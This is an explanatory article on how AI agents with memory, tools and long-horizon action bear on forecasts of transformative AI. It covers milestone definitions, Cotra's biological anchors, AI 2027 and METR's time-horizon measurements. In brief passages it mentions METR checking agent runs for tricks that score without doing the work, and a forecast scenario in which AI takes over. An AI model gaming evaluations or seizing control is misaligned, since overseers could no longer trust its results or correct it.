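# Do AI agents with memory and long-horizon action change forecasts of transformative AI?

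## What is being forecast, and what do memory, tools and long action add to an AI model?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers have tried for decades to estimate when it will arrive, and they made most of their well-known forecasts when AI models took in a question and gave back an answer. The leading systems now also work as agents, which pursue a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool such as a search engine or a programming environment, and checking the result. Agents can keep notes as they work, and the best finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

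In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra published a report with a median date of 2050, according to a review of past methods in *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Suppose someone adopted that date in 2020, or a nearer one in 2024, and now sees an agent complete a day of expert work. Whether they should change the date, and whether by months or decades, depends on which event it refers to and how much of the agent's success they had already expected.

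### The milestones

A 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of either 2047 or 2116. The AI Futures Project notes that the difference came from how AGI was defined.

AGI usually means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that a model released in late 2025 more or less met this definition, but Cotra recounted in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she and others objected. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter test, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which requires a system to be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best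 humans' lead over the median professional, across virtually all cognitive tasks.

Other milestones concern AI research alone. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more advanced. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Either system could exist inside one company for some time while the rest of the economy changed little. Transformative AI differs from all of these milestones because it is defined by its effects in the world, and a capability can precede its effects by years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates capabilities from effects for this reason, and adds other dates people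 sometimes mean, such as the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

The exact definition of a milestone matters more when the milestone is closer. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait. She splits the automation of any sector into three stages. At "adequacy", the AI could make some progress without humans, however slowly. At "parity", the sector would lose more from removing the AI than from removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only makes a computer play worse.

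One person can therefore forecast several quite different dates without contradiction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a median of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to maintain AI and win wars. The later milestone includes mining, construction and fully autonomous manufacturing. Cotra's medians for two similar milestones were early 2030 and mid-2032. The physical milestone comes later in both forecasts because robots and factories have to exist before AI can run them.

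Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep itself going without people. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

### A timeline is a distribution

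Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone. The single year that people quote is normally the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 10% date is five years before the median, and the 90% date is more than fifty years after it. This long right tail is typical, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it by decades. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow over time, which adds more delay to the scenarios that are already late.

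When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely single year, the mode, comes before the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of rapid progress, caused some confusion on this point. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

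The long tail also makes subtracting one median from another misleading. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects TED-AI only about 1.75 years later. Each stage has a small chance of taking very long, and together these chances make the TED-AI median later. Reaching research parity early would also suggest that progress is fast in general.

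New evidence can change a forecaster's probabilities substantially before it changes the year they quote. Greenblatt reported his response to the agents of early 2026 mainly as a change in probability. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

Many forecast dates are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove them wrong. Under that assumption, Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of reaching the researcher milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

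### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own receives a passage of text, produces a continuation and stops. It cannot open a file, and nothing carries over from one exchange to the next unless someone includes it in the next passage. A scaffold is ordinary software around the model that makes up for these limits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the running record of an organisation that tests AI agents, says the scaffold supplies tools and manages the loop. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a more elaborate scaffold for forecasting. It leads a model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents, which are further copies of the model that each take part of the job.

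An agent might be asked to fix an online shop's software, which fills several thousand files and sometimes books late-evening orders under the next day's date. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model replies with a short plan and a request to search the code for every place that writes an order date. The scaffold runs the search and sends back the result, together with everything that came before. After reading two of the files, the model writes a small test that places an order at 11 p.m. The scaffold runs the test, which fails, so the agent can now reproduce the bug. The model then changes a line of code. The new test passes, but two older tests for invoices now fail because the invoice code contained its own correction for the wrong date.

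A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds that limit. So the model writes a note in a file saying that the date conversion happens in two places and that changing only the first breaks the invoices. When the scaffold later cuts or condenses the older part of the record, the note is still in the file and can be put back into the window. The model revises its plan, removes the second conversion, requests the full set of tests and stops when they pass. The model makes the decisions throughout, and the scaffold carries them out.

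If the file outlasts the job and an agent reads it before the next bug, it is persistent memory. People disagree about whether such files can replace the learning an employee does over months. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but he named continual learning as one of two limits that seemed especially plausible to him.

The loop helps largely by letting a model recover from its mistakes, whereas a model that answers once has to be right the first time. METR's example of a typical task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. According to Greenblatt, agents do best when they can build a set of tests and then work against it for a very long time, because a bad decision shows up as a failed test and does little lasting harm. This also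 explains why agents struggle when the result is hard to check. The loop then provides no feedback for correcting mistakes, so the agent depends on the model's own judgement.

Better scaffolds can therefore raise performance without a new model. Greenblatt thought they were quite important once a task would fill about a third of the context window, but he attributed most of the difference between agents' best and weaker results to the kind of task.

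By December 2026, agents can do work much larger than fixing single bugs. In the spring, Greenblatt tried them on two software projects that would take people roughly 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and gave occasional reminders, and the agents produced what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, limited mostly by weakness at finding and choosing ideas. That weakness may have shrunk since. In August, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts in research taste, the skill of picking promising directions, on problems with checkable answers. METR has warned since May that its tasks cannot reliably measure agents that handle more than 16 hours of expert work.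 In mathematics, several AI systems scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that agents settled more than a dozen open questions with machine-checked proofs or counterexamples.

### Four ways for agents to move a date

Results like these can bear on a forecast through four channels: level, rate, requirement and feedback. A simple model keeps them apart. METR expresses ability on long tasks as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, then

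wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to go. Suppose there are ten, at 5.5 months each, so that the milestone is 55 months away.

*Level* means AI is already closer to the milestone than the forecaster thought. If the present horizon is twice what was assumed, nine doublings remain and the wait falls to about 50 months.

*Rate* means that AI is improving faster. With a doubling time of 4 months, the same ten doublings take 40 months.

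*Requirement* means that the milestone requires less than the forecaster thought. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year instead of three, the horizon has to double about 1.6 fewer times, so the milestone arrives almost nine months sooner at the original pace.

*Feedback* means that agents speed up the research that produces better agents, so the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take about 36 months.

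Doubling the level saves one doubling however far away the milestone is, but a faster rate saves time on every doubling that remains. With thirty doublings to go, the same change of rate would save nearly four years. Someone who forecasts a very late date should therefore care more about evidence on the pace of progress than about any single impressive agent.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, added newly tested models to its data (level). In it, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (rate), and reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one (requirement). His median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland made a similar change to the doubling time, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

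The change of requirement has the weakest evidence of the three. Kokotajlo made it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. By August, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

A forecaster who already expected research to speed up as AI neared full automation has included that acceleration in the original date, and Greenblatt warns against adding it again when it appears. The forecast should move earlier or later only if the speed-up differs from what the forecaster expected. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its dates for full coding automation back by about three to five years, largely because it now expected less help from AI before that point. Eleven months later, by contrast, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report on Anthropic,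 the company that makes Claude, that AI had sped up progress there to 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

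## Did earlier forecasts already assume capable agents?

Agents can be double-counted in the same way. Someone who expected in 2021 that AI assistants would be doing useful work by 2026 has little reason to revise their forecast when they do, and less than someone who thought this would take a vastly larger training run. The main forecasts made between 2020 and early 2025 differ a good deal in what they assumed about agents. Several forecasters have since changed their dates, but anyone who adopted a date from one of these forecasts also adopted its assumptions about agents.

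### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was for some time the most detailed forecast of transformative AI, and Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* called it the most informative. Cotra gave no timetable for agents. She captured her view of long tasks in a single parameter, the effective horizon length, which strongly affected the forecast date.

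Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the method. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model that would be transformative when run in many copies. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and then when someone could pay for it. For the first estimate she used the human brain as a yardstick. In her main version, the model performs about as many arithmetic operations (FLOP) as a brain does for each second's worth of experience, and the cost of training depends on how much experience it needs:

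training compute = FLOP per second of experience × number of lessons × seconds of experience per lesson

A "lesson" here is one piece of feedback. Cotra estimated the number of lessons from the model's size. The last factor is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in "subjective seconds". For a language model, one subjective second is the time it needs to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second.

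A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after every prediction, while a model learning to run a month-long experiment might get feedback only at the end. If both models need feedback the same number of times, the second needs about 2.6 million times as much experience, and therefore 2.6 million times as much training compute.

Cotra didn't know which kind of training a transformative model would need, so she spread her bets over three cases:

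| Case | Experience per lesson | Central estimate of training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

She put most of the remaining 35% on other comparisons, ranging from the computation a brain does while growing up (10²⁸ FLOP) to all the computation nervous systems did during evolution (10⁴¹ FLOP). She kept 10% for the possibility that every one of these estimates was far too low. For scale, Google trained PaLM, a large language model from 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

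To turn these amounts of compute into years, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Together these trends produce about 1.3 doublings a year in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. A horizon a thousand times longer requires ten more doublings, which delays the date by nearly eight years. The centres of the short and long cases differ by a factor of 100,000, or about thirteen years. The actual delay in her model could be longer, because she capped each of the three trends.

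The combined result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She named the effective horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

Effective horizon length, which describes training in Cotra's forecast, differs from METR's time horizon, which measures what the finished agent can do. An agent may manage a day of work without having been trained on day-long tasks, because it can split the work into short pieces or because skills from short problems carry over. Cotra acknowledged in 2020 that splitting up long tasks could help a lot. Agents that work for a day are therefore only indirect evidence about her forecast. They suggest that the lower-compute end of her range was closer to the truth, provided that developers didn't need very long training tasks to produce them.

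### Why Cotra moved to 2040

Two years later, Cotra's median was 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. For example, if building an AI scientist would take ten more years at the current pace, it would take only one year once AI systems had made the research ten times faster.

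The lower bar also made long lessons less necessary. Cotra had thought that learning to pick up new skills was the ability most likely to require them. A model might have to practise on many skills that each take a person hours or longer to master, with each skill counting as a single lesson. This had raised her median estimate of the horizon to several hours. By 2022 she had seen little evidence that anyone could train this ability more efficiently, but she decided that the first transformative models could probably do without it, because a model that writes AI code can learn from short exercises and the many existing programs.

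Cotra moved her forecast date earlier partly because she no longer considered human-like learning a requirement. She saw little sign of progress towards it at the time. Anyone who thinks automated AI researchers will have to learn on the job, as people do, has reason to add back some of the years she removed.

Her other reasons had less to do with agents. She now gave explicit weight to the possibility that language models would become transformative with little change beyond scaling to roughly the size of a brain. She expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, some benchmarks had fallen faster than forecasters predicted, and she had underestimated nearly tenfold how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. One reader objected that computing power already limited AI research more than labour did, so automating the researchers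 would speed it up much less than she supposed. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her original figures for the growth of effective compute were too low.

### Forecasts that gave agents a date

Cotra's approach left open what AI would be able to do in any particular year. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to fill that gap with a year-by-year history of the future, written more than a year before ChatGPT. In his version of 2022, people dream of assistants that could go online and buy a USB stick or build a professor's website. In his 2024, models write notes to themselves between steps, a simple kind of working memory, but they drift off task and into gibberish. In his 2025, developers lose interest in making models bigger and try to make them run longer inside "bureaucracies", his term for arrangements of many model calls, much like today's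 scaffolds. They also work on online learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use. By 2026, the assistants do lucrative work, but the world economy grows no faster than before.

Some of this happened early. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story. In a later comment, he said that his median forecast had been about 2029 when he wrote the essay, and that AI takes over in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He suspected that many readers who thought such things were at least twenty years away had found his account of 2026 about right, without noticing how close it was to the end of the story.

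Kokotajlo and those readers expected much the same agents in 2026 but disagreed by decades about when transformative AI would follow. The agents' arrival alone therefore gives neither side much reason to change its forecast. Both sides would still need to find out whether agents like these speed up AI research, and whether anything important is still missing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included the step from chatbot to agent in his forecast. His *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) projected three sources of progress to 2027. The abstract in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) puts growth in training compute and gains from better algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year each, which together make effective compute grow roughly tenfold a year. The third source was "unhobbling", his word for removing the restrictions that keep a model from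 using abilities it already has. These improvements included long-term memory, tool use and more time to think before answering.

He compared AI's progress between 2019 and 2023 to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size, together with unhobbling, would, he argued, produce something a company could employ like a remote worker. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

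Aschenbrenner gave yearly rates for compute and algorithms but none for unhobbling, which makes that part of his argument hard to check. But he was clearly counting on unhobbling. His date requires agents with tools and good memory, so their arrival is no reason to bring the date forward. If agents still lacked useful long-term memory in 2027, that would be a reason to push the date back.

Benjamin Todd was more cautious about agents in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published in March 2025. He compared GPT-4 to a bright new colleague who answers a question or two on the first day and then leaves. Bigger models, training in reasoning and longer thinking had already improved the answers, and the next stage was to give the model memory and tools so that it could complete whole jobs. At the time, the best models could do software tasks that took people a little under an hour.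 Extending the trend in task length, Todd projected that models would handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 and projects of several weeks by the end of 2028.

Todd also called agents the most uncertain of his four sources of progress, because good tests of them were scarce and they might need a more fundamental breakthrough. In his view, the best argument against his case was that AI might become superhuman at short, clear problems and remain a tool for everything else. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to success and works best when someone can check the result quickly. But much of what people do at work is ill-defined, depends on a lot of background knowledge and takes months to judge. Todd thought the central question in AI forecasting was perhaps whether AI could keep taking on longer tasks.

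Todd's forecast was that either AI would reach roughly human level by about 2030 or progress would slow considerably, because money and research staff couldn't keep growing at the current pace much beyond then. Agents helped determine which outcome to expect, so evidence about them matters more to this forecast than to Aschenbrenner's argument. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judged several of his earlier numbers too slow. The October 2026 version of the article refers to projects of several months instead of several weeks.

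### What *AI 2027* assumed

A month after Todd's article, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario that was much more specific. In it, personal assistants that can use a computer are unreliable and struggle to find users in mid-2025, while coding agents take instructions over workplace chat and sometimes save a programmer days. By early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster but is bad at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. They compare it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

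In this story, AI starts to speed up AI research before it can handle long tasks reliably. That assumption is plausible because a manager can split a day's work into smaller pieces.

In the AI 2027 scenario, memory changes in January 2027 with Agent-2, which OpenBrain trains almost continuously on games, coding problems and research problems. OpenBrain also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Every day it updates the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, by training on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress.

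Agent-2's near-continuous training differs from giving an agent a file of notes to read at the start of a job, because what Agent-2 learns becomes part of the model, and every copy that gets the new weights has it. It also differs from the way an employee learns, because the lessons come mainly from OpenBrain's training programme, and none come from months spent in a particular office. A forecaster who adopted this scenario has therefore already assumed near-continuous training by early 2027, but not necessarily an agent that gets to know its workplace.

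Even contributors to AI 2027 drew very different dates from similar material. The project's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 scenario had such systems arriving in 2027. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that supplied one of the estimates, explained its view in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Its median was January 2032 using the forecast's model alone, and November 2033 after allowing for considerations outside the model.

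### Surveys and trend lines

Surveys usually ask when AI will achieve something and leave respondents to imagine how. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated in December 2024 when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Some respondents may have pictured a chatbot producing a proof in one go and others a team of agents working for weeks, but the median doesn't show which they assumed. The 2023 survey of AI academics has the same limitation.

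If a survey doesn't state what its respondents assumed about agents, readers have little way to tell how much today's agents would have surprised the respondents. It would be a mistake to treat everything agents have done since the survey as unexpected, or to treat it all as already included in the forecasts.

Forecasts that extend a trend line can assume more capable agents without mentioning them. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start" and discusses the growth of METR's time horizon. The recent points on METR's trend line are agents' results, so anyone who extends it assumes that better tools, memory and training will keep lengthening the time horizon at the same rate. A new result on the line confirms the forecast, and only one well above or below it is a reason to change the date.

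The dates in this table are the ones the forecasters gave at the time.

| Forecast | Published | Assumption about agents | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | September 2020 | No timetable for agents; training needs a median of several hours of experience per lesson | Transformative AI: median 2050 |
| *What 2026 looks like* | August 2021 | Assistants that run for longer and do lucrative work by 2026 | Author's median about 2029 |
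| Cotra's update | 2022 | Models trained on short lessons can automate most AI research; human-like learning can come later | Transformative AI: median 2040 |
| Survey of AI academics | 2023 | None stated | AGI: median 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Chatbots become agents with tools and long-term memory | AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| Survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | None stated | Major open problem in mathematics: median about 2054 |
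| 80,000 Hours (Todd) | March 2025 | Agents complete projects of several weeks by the end of 2028, though this is the least certain part | AGI by about 2030, or much slower progress |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Unreliable agents in 2025; near-continuous training from January 2027 | Superhuman AI: 2027 the most likely year, medians later |

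## How is the ability to do long tasks measured, and how fast has it grown?

Many recent forecasts extend a trend line from METR's tests of AI agents on software and research tasks. METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa and colleagues measured tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, because they wanted a single unit that would work for both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025. Ordinary benchmarks give the percentage of questions a model gets right, but these percentages aren't comparable across benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

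### From test runs to a number of hours

The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to use a graphics chip, so that the tool runs 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

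METR measured how long the tasks take by timing professionals with about five years' experience on average. For most of the longer tasks, it paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times for them.

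An agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six in METR's current procedure. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for tricks that earn a high score without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

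chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a larger β means success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The curve therefore treats every doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty, an assumption that Fithian disputes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

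METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap is wider when the curve is flatter.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths.

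| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 8 | 40% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | 12% |

The curve that makes these results most likely has h = 2 hours and β ≈ 0.96. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks is two hours long. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 4.2 times shorter, so its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes.

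METR's actual calculation differs mainly in giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. To show the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of results.

### What the hours mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task in hours of human work, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent that runs all night hasn't shown a long horizon if a person could have done the same job in twenty minutes.

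A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could each take one. Searching ten million words for a single fact doesn't count as long, since many readers could split up the text. Extra workers help much less with debugging a complex system, where each fix depends on the last. So an agent can do a huge amount of work without having a long time horizon.

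An agent's success rate varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks the agent reliably completes can therefore delegate those with much more confidence than the 50% figure suggests.

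The human hours used to measure task length are those of a capable newcomer. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from METR's own code to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At those ratios, someone who knows the code might finish an eight-hour task in between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The comparison covered only a handful of problems, but it's a reason not to equate an eight-hour horizon with a full day of an experienced employee's output.

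### Seven months, then about four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first version of their paper, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in the later version. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days).

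They trust this growth rate more than any single measurement. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long, which raises the trend line without changing its slope much. Even if every measurement were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given length only a little over three doublings later, which is just under two years at one doubling every seven months.

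Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and estimated that models would reach it around mid-2029. They chose a month partly because new employees take roughly that long to settle in and become useful. If the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the date would be around 2027, but they had data on only seven leading models from that period and had low confidence in the faster trend.

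In January 2026, METR replaced the test with a larger one, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new test, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

About half of the change from seven months to 131 days comes from starting the line in 2023 instead of 2019, so it doesn't show a sudden acceleration. On the old test, the doubling time over the shorter period was already 165 days. The new tasks account for the rest, because they lowered the readings for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Measured from 2019, with the old readings for the earliest models, the doubling time was still 196 days. The choice of starting year matters for forecasts because the difference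 between 196 and 131 days adds up to nearly two years over ten doublings.

The evidence for faster recent growth is still fairly strong, since both tests show it. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old test and 89 on the new one, though from fewer models. More recently, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

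The table shows METR's readings on the newer test for some of the leading models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
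| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours, corrected to 12 | 6 to 98 hours, before the correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR removed a term from its calculation that had made every curve slightly too flat, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from the 14.5 hours AIGazine had reported to 11 hours 59 minutes.

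The last two intervals overlap almost completely, so these readings alone can't establish how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because the models were tested on the same tasks. But in its January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR warns against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

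### The gap between 50% and 80%

An employer usually wants work that succeeds more than half the time. In the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but their doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons then widened. METR first measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, the latter about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Opus 4.6, METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. Blockchain News reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

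Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shape of the curve. Even strong agents occasionally fail a very easy task. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR tested this effect by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this strictly improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio between the horizons dropped from about ten to about four, close to the ratio for earlier models.

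So the low 80% figures for the two Opus models seem to come in good part from a few failures on easy tasks, and they may understate how reliably these agents do medium-length work. Those failures still matter to anyone who can't check the output. If both horizons grow at the same pace, a tenfold gap means the 80% horizon reaches any given length 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon, or about 14 months later at 131 days per doubling.

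Some jobs need success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at that level, because measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks leave out most kinds of work in the economy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether software was a special case by applying the same approach to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and human completion times that were often estimates. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so the individual results are rough.

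| Type of work | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
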